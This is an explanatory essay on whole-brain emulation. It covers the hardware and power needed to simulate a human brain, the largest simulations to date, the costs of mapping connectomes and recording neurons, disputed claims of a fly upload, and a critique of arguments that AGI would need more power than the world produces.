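If each synapse takes up 16 bytes, the 170 trillion synapses fill 2.7 petabytes, which is within Schons's range. A simulation that updates every synapse 10,000 times a second has to read 27 exabytes per second. An H100 can read about 3 terabytes per second from its memory, so running in real time would take nine million of them. The computation needs only about 209,000. A cluster of 209,000 H100s would therefore run at least 43 times slower than real time, and its arithmetic circuits would be idle for most of the run.

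The gap between how fast computers calculate and how fast they fetch data has widened for decades, and engineers call it the memory wall. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, peak computing speed has grown about 3-fold every two years, memory bandwidth 1.6-fold, and the bandwidth of the links between chips 1.4-fold. Over twenty years, those rates compound to increases of about 59,000-fold, 110-fold and 29-fold. Memory capacity has also grown more slowly than computing speed. El Capitan is about 42,400 times as fast as Japan's Earth Simulator was in 2004, but has 540 times the memory.

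The links between chips are a further problem because a neuron's targets can be anywhere in the machine. To run in real time with 0.1-millisecond steps, the processors must update everything and exchange spikes within that time. Adding processors gives each one less to calculate but increases the number of messages between them. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis that found memory bandwidth and the delay in the links to be key bottlenecks for every type of neuron it covered, from point neurons to multi-compartment ones.

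### Event-driven simulation

Most of the updates to synapses are unnecessary. If a synapse receives one spike per second and the program updates it every 0.1 milliseconds, no spike arrives in 9,999 of every 10,000 steps. Between spikes, the synapse's state only decays, and for many models a formula gives the decay over any interval. An event-driven simulation updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. It applies the formula for the elapsed time, then adds the effect of the spike.

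This makes each update take more computation, perhaps 100 FLOP instead of 8. But at one spike per second, each synapse needs only 100 FLOP/s instead of 80,000, and all 170 trillion synapses together need 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Memory traffic also falls steeply.

Hodgkin-Huxley neurons benefit much less. Their state changes continuously and no simple formula predicts it, so the program still has to update them at every step. In the moderately complex scenario, the neurons need 3.0 × 10^17 FLOP/s regardless of how the synapses are handled. The total falls to 3.1 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about 44 times less than before. Zanichelli and colleagues claim a saving of "several orders of magnitude" even in this scenario. That seems too high for the human brain, since their own figure for neurons limits the saving to a factor of 47.

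The savings also shrink when a network is densely connected and very active, because keeping track of so many events takes time. Few GPU simulation programs support the method so far. Some neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate spiking neurons, are event-driven by design. The largest such system that Zanichelli and colleagues mention is Hala Point at Sandia National Laboratories in the US, with 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. A human brain has about 75 times as many neurons and 1,300 times as many synapses.

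### The power bill

The time-based estimate of 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s would require about 209,000 H100 GPUs, at 67 teraFLOP/s each. At 700 watts per GPU, they would draw 146 megawatts, which is as much power as seven million human brains use but only a seventh of the capacity of the largest AI data centre.

With event-driven synapses, about 4,700 GPUs could do the arithmetic, but they don't have enough memory to hold the model. The model takes up 1 to 3 petabytes and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so storing it takes 12,500 to 37,500 H100s. Rounding outwards for uncertainty gives 10,000 to 40,000 GPUs, which draw 7 to 28 megawatts.

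Schons also arrives at 20,000 GPUs for the simplest neurons, but assumes a higher speed per chip. For 20,000 chips to supply 10 exaFLOP/s, each must reach 500 teraFLOP/s. An H100 exceeds that only in the circuits that multiply large, dense blocks of numbers, which AI models rely on. A brain's connections are sparse and irregular, so a simulation can make little use of those circuits. The same problem affects Zanichelli and colleagues' comparison with Colossus, xAI's cluster of 100,000 H100s. They put its speed at over 100 exaFLOP/s, or 1,000 teraFLOP/s per chip, and conclude that it could simulate a human brain. At 67 teraFLOP/s per chip, Colossus would have 6.7 exaFLOP/s, about half of what the moderately complex scenario needs without event-driven synapses.

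Both power estimates are probably too low. They count only the GPUs, not the cooling, networking and other computers in the data centre, and they assume that the software gets the most out of each chip. Accounting for limited memory bandwidth would raise the 146-megawatt figure many times over. The event-driven range assumes that tens of thousands of GPUs can deliver spikes to one another on time, which nobody has shown for a network of this size. Long-term learning would need extra data for every synapse and could double the memory. More detailed neurons would also need more computation. With 100 compartments instead of five, the neurons alone would need 6 × 10^18 FLOP/s, or about 90,000 GPUs. Stiefel and Coggan get far higher power figures by scaling up from the Blue Brain Project's very detailed neurons. Neither estimate includes the computation needed to fit the model to biological data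 beforehand, which Zanichelli and colleagues thought too variable to estimate.

Simulating a whole brain would be an expensive way to get intellectual work done, even if everything went well. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, 7 to 28 megawatts costs $700 to $2,800 an hour. If a GPU rents for $2 an hour, the hardware costs $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. Boaz Barak's rough ceiling for a system that could replace workers at scale was $1,000 an hour. The simulated person would cost at least twenty times that and think no faster than a real one.

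### The largest runs so far

Lu, Du and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai have come closest to simulating a whole human brain (*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, 2024). Their network had 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses and ran on 14,012 GPUs. According to the 2022 preprint of the same title, the simulation ran 65 times slower than real time when neurons fired about 7 times a second on average, 78.8 times slower at 15, and 118.8 times slower at 30. All three rates are well above the average that the brain's energy supply allows. Extrapolating to one spike per second suggests that the simulation would still have run about 50 times slower than real time, so much of the delay probably didn't depend on the number of spikes.

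Schons attributes the slowdown mainly to communication, because GPUs sat idle waiting for data from one another. The Fudan team had already worked hard to reduce these delays. *On the path toward brain-scale simulations* (Wang and Aimone, 2024) describes how the team reduced congestion by letting GPUs within a group exchange data directly but sending messages between groups through a single bridge. The team also overlapped sending, computing and receiving where it could.

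The run was smaller than its number of neurons suggests. It had about 560 synapses per neuron, so its total number of synapses was 28% of what Zanichelli and colleagues assume for the human brain. Wang and Aimone, who use a higher total for the brain, put it at roughly a tenth. All the neurons followed the same simple model, in steps of 1 millisecond. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), which describes a run of the same size on the Fudan platform, lists 16 gigabytes of memory per GPU. Across 14,012 GPUs, that is less than 5 bytes per synapse. The network fit in so little memory because the team's program, according to Golosio and colleagues, does not store information about individual synapses.

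In 2025 a Japanese and American team simulated a much smaller brain region in more detail. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes their model of the whole mouse cortex, with almost 10 million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions. It ran on the Fugaku supercomputer, which according to the Allen Institute has 158,976 nodes (separate computers linked together). Spread over the entire machine, the model averages about 60 neurons per node, whereas each GPU in the Fudan run handled about six million.

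A group at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany, with Italian colleagues, aims to simulate a network of 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on JUPITER, Europe's first exascale supercomputer (at least 10^18 FLOP/s). The network would have about as many neurons as the human cortex, but less than a quarter as many as the whole brain. Unlike the Fudan program, theirs stores each synapse. JUPITER has roughly 23,500 GPUs, so the plan agrees fairly well with the estimate of 10,000 to 40,000 GPUs for a whole brain.

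The full JUPITER run does not seem to have taken place yet. Golosio and colleagues projected the figure of 20 billion neurons from tests on another supercomputer, Italy's Leonardo. They ran a network on up to 1,024 GPUs, with 225,000 neurons and 2.5 billion synapses per GPU, or about 230 million neurons in total. For larger networks, they had four GPUs each build their share as if the rest of the network existed, and measured the memory and time this took. No neurons fired in these trials, so they don't show how fast the full network would run. Their most realistic test was a model of 32 visual areas of the macaque cortex, with 4.1 million neurons and 24 billion synapses. It ran about 15 times slower than real time on 32 GPUs.

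In March 2026, *We're about to simulate a human brain on a supercomputer* described the Jülich team as still preparing for the simulation. That June, NVIDIA's *At ISC, JUPITER Shows What Exascale Science Looks Like* presented four leading projects on the same supercomputer. The brain project was an AI model trained on images of tissue from 21 post-mortem brains, and it did not simulate neurons firing.

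### What a run with statistical wiring shows

These simulations have no mouse or human connectome to copy, so they fill in most of their wiring from statistics. The Fudan team extrapolated its wiring from an MRI scan of one of the authors, which shows roughly how strongly regions are connected but not individual synapses. In the network Golosio and colleagues used for their scaling tests, any neuron could connect to any other at random.

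Such runs test whether a computer and its software can hold a network of a given size and deliver its spikes, and how long that takes. To check their program, the Fudan team inserted a small test circuit into the full network and compared its behaviour with that of the same circuit run on ordinary processors. The comparison showed that the simulator followed its equations correctly, but it didn't test whether the equations or the wiring resemble a brain.

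The team fitted the model to functional MRI recordings of a person at rest and during a visual task. But functional MRI measures blood oxygen, which reflects the combined activity of many neurons over seconds, and many different wirings could produce the same signal. A good match is therefore evidence about the activity of whole regions. This may be enough for some medical questions, such as how abnormal activity spreads in epilepsy. Markus Diesmann, who leads the Jülich work, also argues that "large networks can do qualitatively different things than small ones", and researchers can only study these differences by running large networks.

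A more basic problem with statistical wiring as a route to AGI is that a person's knowledge of a language presumably depends on which particular neurons connect and how strongly, so a random network with the right averages would not contain it. The network would have to learn the language, as a child does. Wang and Aimone list learning among the features that simulations have yet to add, and expect it to raise the cost considerably. At its slowest rate, the Fudan model took about ten hours to simulate about five minutes of brain activity. A twenty-year upbringing at that rate would take about 2,400 years.

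## The biological data that brain emulation still lacks

If researchers could copy an adult's brain, the simulated brain would not need an upbringing. They would need to know how that person's neurons connect, how each neuron responds to its inputs, and how the synapses change with experience. Faster computers would not supply this information. Nobody has yet built a digital version of the worm *C. elegans* that behaves like a real one, although the worm has only about 300 neurons and Schons notes that a single chip from the 1980s could have run simple models of 2,000.

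### Mapping the connections

To map a connectome, researchers chemically fix a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software aligns the images and traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The images must be very sharp because the gap at a synapse is only 20 to 30 nanometres wide. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images at a resolution of 10 nanometres would take up about one exabyte (a million terabytes) for a mouse brain and 2,000 to 2,800 exabytes for a human brain. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons puts the world's total data storage at tens or hundreds of thousands of exabytes.

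Complete maps exist only for small animals. Researchers have mapped about ten worms, and in October 2024 the FlyWire Consortium finished an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* describes a later map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with over 166,000 neurons. The largest mapped samples from mammals are about a cubic millimetre. The mouse sample, from the visual cortex, is roughly 0.2% of the brain and has about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The human sample is 0.00007% of a brain and contains about 16,000 cells, of which proofreaders had fully checked only 104.

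Proofreading takes so long because tracing software sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or joins two together, and long neurons give it more chances to make these errors. If the software makes one error per 100,000 slices, a fibre that runs 5 millimetres through 50-nanometre slices will contain one error on average, because it crosses 100,000 of them. A proofreader needs 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron, but can need 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron. The full cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 for zebrafish larvae. For rodents, proofreading alone still costs about $1,000 per neuron.

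In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, estimated that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200 to $300 million and proofreading it another $7 to $21 billion. Google Research has since released PATHFINDER, a program that learned what real neurons look like from thousands of human-checked examples and rejects joins that would produce an implausible neuron. Schons credits it with an 84-fold gain in proofreading speed, from the 800 cubic micrometres per hour he derives from the Wellcome Trust's estimate of about 100,000 person-years to the 67,200 that Google's results imply.

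The starting figure of 800 seems too low. A mouse brain has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres, so 100,000 person-years at 2,000 hours a year works out to 2,500 cubic micrometres per hour. PATHFINDER's gain is then only 27-fold, but that would still cut the work on a mouse brain to about 3,700 person-years. At the pay implied by the Wellcome Trust's figures, this would cost $260 to $780 million, not far above the cost of imaging. A human brain is about 2,800 times larger, so at the same speed it would take ten million person-years and cost $0.7 to $2.2 trillion. A human connectome is therefore affordable only if software removes nearly all of the remaining human work.

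Expansion microscopy might help with that. Researchers soak the tissue in a gel that swells to about 20 times its original width, so an ordinary light microscope, which can't resolve anything smaller than about 200 nanometres, can see details of 10 nanometres. They can also stain particular proteins, whereas electron microscopes produce grey images that show little of a cell's chemistry. E11 Bio, a nonprofit, uses this staining to read a barcode in each neuron, a random combination of about 20 proteins, so that software can match the pieces of a broken neuron. Twenty proteins, each present or absent, allow about a million combinations, so many of a mouse's 70 million neurons would share a barcode, but neighbours rarely would. The neurons have to make these proteins while the animal is alive, which would be hard to justify in a person. Size is also a problem, since a human brain expanded 24-fold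 in each dimension would fill 18 cubic metres.

Published cost estimates for a human connectome differ mostly because they assume different prices per neuron. For 86 billion neurons, one cent each comes to about $1 billion, ten cents to $9 billion and one dollar to $86 billion. At the current rodent price of $1,000 per neuron, the total would be $86 trillion. In his guide, Schons notes that ten cents per neuron would bring the project close to the cost of past megaprojects such as the Human Genome Project. In a later essay, he instead takes the cost of a mouse connectome, in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, and multiplies it by 1,000, which gives about $100 billion for the first human map and tens of billions for each one after that. This estimate assumes today's prices for microscopes and storage, but almost fully automated proofreading.

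### Recording how neurons respond

Two neurons with the same shape and connections can behave differently if they have different ion channels or receptors, so modellers also need recordings from living brains. Electrodes can time individual spikes to the millisecond, but record from a few thousand neurons at most. Calcium imaging can record from up to a million. Researchers engineer neurons to make a protein that glows when the cell is active, and film them through a microscope. The glow changes slowly and most recordings take only 1 to 30 frames per second, so they miss many individual spikes. Schons considers more than 40 frames per second ideal.

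| Animal | Neurons | Largest share recorded at once | Typical speed of such recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | About 50% | 1.7 frames per second, in sessions of 16 minutes |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | 70 to 80% | 1 frame per second, for about two hours |
| Adult fruit fly | 140,000 | About 1% | 8 to 12 frames per second |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 to 2% | 6 to 10 frames per second |
| Human | 86 billion | Close to 0% (hundreds of neurons) | Electrodes, with millisecond timing |

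Recordings of neural activity are much worse in flies than in zebrafish larvae, although their brains have similar numbers of neurons. The larva is transparent, while a fly's brain scatters light and its neurons are packed too tightly to tell apart. Researchers have used a newer method, voltage imaging, to film 25,000 to 33,000 neurons at over 200 frames per second, but in only one larva.

Recording every neuron in a human brain 200 times per second would produce 17 trillion measurements per second. The best mouse recordings produce about 20 million, nearly a million times fewer. Schons expects whole-mouse recordings to be decades away and human ones centuries away, if they are possible at all.

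Passive recordings also can't fully determine a model's settings, because many different settings can produce the same activity. A better test is to stimulate one neuron and record how the others respond. Randi and colleagues did this in the worm in 2023 and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the signals often differed from what the wiring predicted, because neurons also influence one another with chemicals released outside synapses, which even a perfect wiring diagram would miss.

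Since nobody can record a whole human brain, Schons hopes that software can learn to predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure and chemistry. Holler and colleagues gave this idea some support in 2021, when they found that the size of a synapse in the mouse cortex predicts its strength. To train such software, researchers would need to record the activity of many tissue samples and then map the same samples. The first cubic millimetre recorded and mapped this way cost about $100 million, and Schons thinks later ones could cost $0.5 to $5 million. He calls the approach speculative and unproven, and can't say how much data it would need.

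### How synapses change

A brain changes its own connections as it learns, so an emulation needs rules for how activity alters each type of synapse and for when connections grow or disappear. Experimenters usually look for such rules in small preparations, where they make two connected neurons fire in a set order many times and check whether the receiving cell then responds more strongly. The best-known rule, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, strengthens a synapse when the sending cell fires just before the receiving one and weakens it when the sending cell fires just after. Zanichelli and colleagues place a model with this rule in the middle of their scale of realism, below one in which connections also grow and disappear. The rules involve more than the timing of spikes, since even a zebrafish larva needs to make new proteins to learn to ignore a repeated stimulus for long.

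Most whole-brain models keep synapse strengths fixed. Electron microscopy destroys the tissue, so it shows each synapse only once and can't reveal how it changed. Recordings last minutes or hours, too short to capture some learning, which takes days. Adding a guessed rule for how synapses change is risky, because small errors can build up until the whole network falls silent or fires uncontrollably.

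A model with fixed synapses reacts to a situation the same way the hundredth time as the first. This would severely handicap a copy of a human brain, even if every other part were perfect.

### Forty years with the worm's wiring

White and colleagues published the worm's connectome in 1986, after tracing neurons by hand on printed photographs and combining sections from five animals. Later work found that up to 40–50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age, and nobody knows how much this matters for an emulation.

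OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, built a digital worm that can crawl. The project had no measurements from worms for most of the ion channels, so it borrowed values from other species. The simulated neurons drove the body but received no feedback from it. In 2024 Zhao and colleagues added this feedback in BAAIWorm, a digital worm that models 136 neurons in great detail and zigzags towards a simulated chemical. They checked five of those neurons against electrical recordings and estimated the rest. The model covers less than half of the nervous system and does little besides move towards the chemical.

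Critics of brain emulation often cite the worm, which shows that a connectome is not enough. It is weaker evidence that emulation can't work, because nobody has collected the other data an emulation would need. A crawling worm bends so much that software loses track of its neurons, and according to Schons, recordings from freely moving worms capture less than a third of them. OpenWorm also had little money and listed only about 125 contributors after a decade. In 2023 Haspel and colleagues proposed measuring how every neuron in the worm responds to its inputs, which would take thousands of hours of experiments. If a model built on those measurements also failed, the critics would have a much stronger case.

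### The fruit fly and the claim of an upload

The fly offers better evidence that wiring alone can explain some behaviour. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the adult fly brain with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Every neuron was a simple integrate-and-fire unit, and software predicted from the images which synapses excite and which inhibit. When the team activated the sugar-sensing neurons, the model correctly predicted which other neurons respond to taste and which ones a fly needs to start feeding. It also reproduced the circuit for cleaning the antennae. However, most of the simulated neurons stayed inactive, and the model had no body.

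Shiu later joined Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that gave the model a body in March 2026. In Eon's video, a virtual fly walks towards food, stops to clean off virtual dust, and eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains the loop, which repeats every 15 milliseconds:

1. Something in the virtual world, such as sugar touching a leg, activates the matching sensory neurons.
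2. The brain model works out how the activity spreads.
3. The program reads a few descending neurons, which in a real fly carry commands from the brain to the body, and turns their activity into instructions such as "turn" or "groom".
4. Separate controllers, already trained to imitate real flies, move the body, and the movement changes what the fly senses.

The brain model therefore chooses among behaviours but doesn't coordinate the legs. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord coordinate them, and Eon's model has none of these neurons. Eon set the links between brain and body partly by hand. It describes the activity in the visual system as "somewhat decorative" because it hardly affects behaviour. The simulated fly has no hunger and can't learn.

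Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, nevertheless announced on X that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. He cited "91% behavior accuracy" without explaining the figure, and later said that the team thought the fly was conscious in a limited sense. In a more careful technical post, the company said that the work does not prove that structure alone is enough to recover everything a fly does.

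Other neuroscientists rejected the claim. Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University told The Verge that Eon was "not even close" to capturing the full brain (reposted by TechYes as *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer*, 2026). Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard, wanted comparisons with real flies on clearly defined measures. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that a short script with rules such as "if dust, groom" could replace the connectome and produce much the same video.

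Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington made a similar point with an experiment, *The digital sphinx* (2026). They connected a model of the worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body through a network trained by reinforcement learning. The fly walked, although worms have no legs, so realistic walking is poor evidence that a model contains a realistic brain. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus went further in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, saying that any random network might work just as well. That seems plausible, but the peer reviewers noted that Brunton's team had not tested a random network, and that a worm's circuits produce rhythms that could be useful for walking. Shiu conceded to The Transmitter that Eon's fly is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

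The male fly's connectome includes the nerve cord, so it could help fill one of the largest gaps in Eon's model. Hobbyists soon used it to play video games such as Doom. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) examined the demonstrations with published code and found that most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The simulated fly that played Beat Saber, a rhythm game, had been trained on a single track and failed on others.

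### Models fitted to brain recordings

Some projects called "digital brains" train AI models on brain recordings and do not try to copy the brain's mechanisms. In 2025 a team at Stanford and elsewhere trained a model on recordings from the visual cortex of mice watching films. The resulting "digital twin" could predict how tens of thousands of neurons would respond to new videos, according to Stanford Medicine. In November 2026 Stanford announced a human version, the Digital Brain Project. The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute describes it as a privately funded effort to train a model on MRI and other brain recordings.

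Such a model is not an emulation, because it learns to predict activity and can use any internal mechanism that does so. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. Asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, the model would probably invent an answer, while an emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. A model trained on MRI data would be even less like an emulation, because MRI doesn't show single neurons.

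The mouse twin is a less clear-cut case. Stanford Medicine (2025) reports that it also predicted the cell types of neurons and some of the connections between them, and that the researchers checked these predictions against electron microscope images of the same mouse's brain. Recordings of single neurons evidently contain some information about wiring, so predictive models could help fill gaps in an emulation. But this doesn't show that the twin computes the way the cortex does.

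### Timelines and the Human Brain Project

Schons expects an accurate emulation of a fly or a larval fish in three to eight years. If that succeeds, he estimates that a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He allows that the human emulation could cost ten times as much and take another 20 to 50 years, which could delay it to the end of the century. His budget also depends on prices falling considerably, because he estimates that the first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion at today's prices. A May 2026 article from the Allen Institute also gives three to eight years for the small animals and "a few decades" for humans, but it is hardly independent support because it is about the report that Schons led and one of the institute's researchers co-wrote. Eon hopes to emulate a mouse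 brain within two years, which looks very unlikely because the largest mouse connectome covers 0.2% of the brain.

Earlier promises are a reason for caution. The Blue Brain Project set out in 2005 to simulate a rodent brain, and the European Union's Human Brain Project took up related goals in 2013 with a budget of roughly €1 billion over a decade. They produced useful tools and partial models of rat brains, the larger ones with about 4.2 million neurons, but fell short of several original aims. Schons now proposes a budget about as large as the Human Brain Project's to emulate a mouse brain. He argues that circumstances have changed, since in 2005 there was no insect connectome and no computer model of even a worm. One reviewer of the sphinx paper, who calls Blue Brain a failure, counters that nobody knows which biological details matter, so collecting more of them may not produce a working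 brain. This question is easiest to settle in small animals, because researchers can add or remove a detail and see whether the model still matches the animal.

Schons doubts that AI will shorten the schedule much, because chemistry and tissue handling limit the speed of many steps. He also expects the first human emulation to combine data from many people, because no single brain could supply enough. It would have the general design of a human brain but no particular person's memories, so it might still need an upbringing.

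## The argument that AGI would need more power than the world produces

Some writers assume that any machine with human intelligence would need at least as much electricity as a simulation of a human brain. Simulating a human brain in real time and in great biological detail would take at least as much electricity as the United States can generate. If these writers are right, AGI is impossible on current chips.

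### Krauss's ten terawatts

In *What, Me Worry?*, a short piece for the website Edge, the physicist Lawrence Krauss (2015) wrote that a computer with the storage and processing capability of the human mind would need more than 10 terawatts (10^13 watts), within a factor of two of all the power humanity was using. He put the brain's power use at 10 watts, which makes computers 10^12 times less efficient. Closing that gap would take about 40 doublings of efficiency, or 120 years at three years per doubling.

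The essay doesn't explain how the figure of 10 terawatts was calculated. Sandberg, whose paper on brain energetics was a reply to Krauss, worked backwards from it. At 25 nanojoules per operation, the average for computers in use at the time, 10 terawatts would power 4 × 10^20 operations per second. That is 400,000 times Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain and higher than most of the estimates Sandberg had collected. The only estimate in the same range was based on counting elements far more numerous than neurons, possibly even single protein molecules.

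Sandberg also checked the figure against what computers could already do. A 100-watt graphics chip uses a hundred-billionth of the power of Krauss's machine, yet such chips could transcribe speech fairly well in 2016, and speech recognition surely takes up more than a hundred-billionth of a brain. The doubling time was also too long. At the 1.57 years per doubling that Sandberg quotes, 40 doublings take 63 years.

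### From a mouse simulation to a superintelligence

Stiefel and Coggan show their working. They start with one of the Blue Brain Project's detailed simulations of mouse cortex and scale up its power use:

1. A simulation of 10 million neurons drew 270 kilowatts and took more than eight hours to simulate one second of activity, about 30,000 times slower than life.
2. A mouse brain has about ten times as many neurons, so it would need 2.7 megawatts.
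3. A human brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as a mouse brain, so it would need 2.7 gigawatts.
4. Comparing this with the brain's 12 watts, they conclude that biological computing is 9 × 10^8 times more energy efficient.
5. They multiply by 30,000 because the simulation ran so slowly, and get a total inefficiency of 2.7 × 10^13.

The last number goes into what they call the Erasi equation, short for the energy requirement of artificial superintelligence:

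E = E_brain × f × G × s

E_brain is the power one brain uses, f is the inefficiency of computers relative to brains, G is the number of people the machine must match together, and s is how far it must surpass them. The paper sets s to 3 because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's. For a machine that surpasses a single person, the equation gives 12 × 2.7 × 10^13 × 1 × 3 = 9.7 × 10^14 watts. For one that surpasses all eight billion people together, it gives 7.8 × 10^24 watts, about 2% of the Sun's output. The United States had a generating capacity of 1.2 × 10^12 watts in February 2022, so the results are about 800 times and 6.5 trillion times that capacity.

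The fourth step contains an error. Dividing 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts gives 2.25 × 10^8, not 9 × 10^8, so the inefficiency factor is four times the value given by the paper's own data. Correcting it lowers the two results to 2.4 × 10^14 and 1.9 × 10^24 watts. The conclusion still holds, because the smaller result is 200 times US capacity and about 14 times humanity's total energy use. Winfield, in *On the simulation (and energy costs) of human intelligence*, gives that total as 539 exajoules for 2010, an average of 17 terawatts.

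With the division corrected, the brain's 12 watts cancel out, since the equation multiplies by them once and f divides by them once. The brain's efficiency therefore has no effect on the result, which is the power of the simulation multiplied by its slowness, the size of the group and three. The answer depends entirely on whether those four numbers belong in the calculation.

According to the paper, allowing for a thousandfold energy saving from emulating a brain, rather than simulating its biology, would "only reduce, but not solve" the problem. But that saving would lower the corrected single-person figure to 2.4 × 10^11 watts, a fifth of US capacity. This is still an absurd amount of power for one machine, but it contradicts the paper's claim that any reasonable assumptions lead to a figure orders of magnitude above a large nation's power use.

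A preprint of the paper, *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, did include the thousandfold saving and arrived at 10^13 watts for a single brain, the same as Krauss's figure. But it used a slowdown of 300,000, when eight hours of computing per simulated second is a slowdown of about 30,000.

### Whether equal intelligence requires equal computation

Stiefel and Coggan's central premise is that a machine can equal human intelligence only by performing equally complex computation at the same rate. They compare thinking to pulling a cart, which takes the same work over a given distance whether an ox or a car pulls it. They therefore consider the machine's design irrelevant. They also rule out "shortcuts" such as 20,000 lines of very clever code, because they think clever algorithms are not robust, flexible or adaptable enough to be intelligent.

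The analogy is weak because the work of pulling a cart depends on force and distance, while the computation needed for a mental task depends on the method. Sorting a million numbers by comparing every pair takes about 5 × 10^11 comparisons, while a standard sorting program produces the same list with about 2 × 10^7. Nobody knows how efficient the brain's methods are, and their efficiency probably varies from task to task.

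Sandberg had made this objection to Krauss years earlier, calling it a mistake to assume that a person and a machine need the same energy for the same cognitive task. Simpler neuron models can save two orders of magnitude and special-purpose chips another one or two, but Sandberg thought the level at which a machine represents the task mattered more. A brain has to build its methods out of living cells, while artificial networks can use operations that neurons cannot carry out locally, such as inverting a large matrix. One program had learned word analogies from 1.6 billion snippets of text in 85 minutes, when a child takes years. The brain's energy use therefore shows only that a system can be that efficient, and other systems could be far better or far worse. Sandberg conceded that his examples came from small domains, and that nobody could calculate the minimum without understanding intelligence.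 Even so, the premise remains unproven, which is enough to undermine a claim of impossibility.

Readers raised similar objections when Stiefel presented the argument on an online forum. One said that AGI had nothing to do with simulating brains. Another pointed out that a 1.5-terabyte hard disk memorises arbitrary data far more efficiently than any imitation of human neurons could, and that a digital mind could also copy itself and share its memories. Stiefel answered that there could be no shortcut, and that a network with 10^7 nodes would not outperform a brain with 10^11 complex neurons. Stiefel later acknowledged that no good measure of computation applies equally well to brains and computers, and asked how many terabytes a person's squash-playing skills would take up. That is a fair question about the hard disk, but the lack of such a measure is just as much a problem for the equation,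 because its factor f is meant to be one.

Computers already do some human work using little energy, which is the obvious evidence against the premise. Stiefel and Coggan do not count this because they exclude success in "limited domains", such as navigating a maze and producing written text. They also call chess a formalised game unlike anything in the real world. They wrote in 2023 that building a footpath takes more computational performance than any advanced AI system had. They are right that a machine can excel at one task without being generally intelligent. But "written text production" is an odd example of a limited domain, since it includes writing software, legal advice and scientific papers. If each new skill counts as another limited domain, it is hard to see what evidence short of a finished AGI could count against their premise.

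In that domain, the energy comparison no longer favours the brain. *More than MACs* estimates that a person speaking 200 words per minute on a 20-watt brain uses 6 joules per word. Assuming about two tokens per word, twelve language models running on Nvidia chips used less, because each chip served many requests at once. The energy per token is roughly m + k/b, where m is the energy for each request's own calculations, k is the energy for fetching the model's parameters from memory, and b is the number of requests in the batch. With a single user, each token therefore takes the full k. A brain is efficient without batching, and its 6 joules also cover seeing, hearing and keeping the body alive. The comparison also doesn't measure the quality of the words. Still, a computer 10^13 times less efficient than a brain at this task would need 6 × 10^13 joules per word, about as much as a gigawatt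 power station produces in 17 hours.

Coggan has not changed position. In 2026, Chiel, Coggan and colleagues wrote that no AI model even attempts the dynamical thinking at which humans excel, and contrasted the brain's 20 watts with a supercomputer's power use, which is over a million times higher.

### A simulation's power as a measure of the brain's computation

Stiefel and Coggan use the Blue Brain simulation to estimate how much computation AGI would need if it had to match the brain. They argue that simple model neurons "will certainly not suffice", because a real neuron's response depends on its branches, proteins and genes as well as its inputs. They consider their estimate a lower bound, since the simulation left out glia, changes in synapses and many processes inside the cell. They add that the brain spends part of its 12 watts on upkeep, so it uses less than that for computing.

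Stiefel and Coggan's simulation needed about 1,460 teraFLOP/s for over eight hours to produce one second of activity in 10 million neurons. Using their scaling factor of 10,000, simulating a human brain in real time would take 4 × 10^23 FLOP/s. This is close to the requirement for the most computationally demanding neuron model Carlsmith considered, and about 400 times the level that Carlsmith thought had less than a 10% chance of being necessary. Stiefel and Coggan show that neurons are complicated, but they don't show that thinking depends on all of that complexity.

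Winfield, a roboticist, proposes as a general rule that simulating almost anything in detail takes more energy than the thing itself uses. His example is the worm *C. elegans*. Simulating its 302 neurons takes about 9 joules per hour, some 2,000 times what a real animal of that size uses. Such a ratio measures the extra energy that simulation takes, which a machine that isn't simulating a brain doesn't need.

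Other comparisons give much smaller ratios. *More than MACs* estimates that the brain performs 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per second per watt. Most of the 170 AI chips it surveyed perform fewer than 3.5 trillion operations per second per watt, but some low-precision chips approach or exceed that. This comparison treats a synapse as a single multiplication, which Stiefel and Coggan would reject as far too simple. Winfield estimates that AlphaGo used 50,000 times as much energy as Lee Sedol's whole body when it beat the Go champion in 2016. That ratio is still hundreds of millions of times smaller than 2.7 × 10^13.

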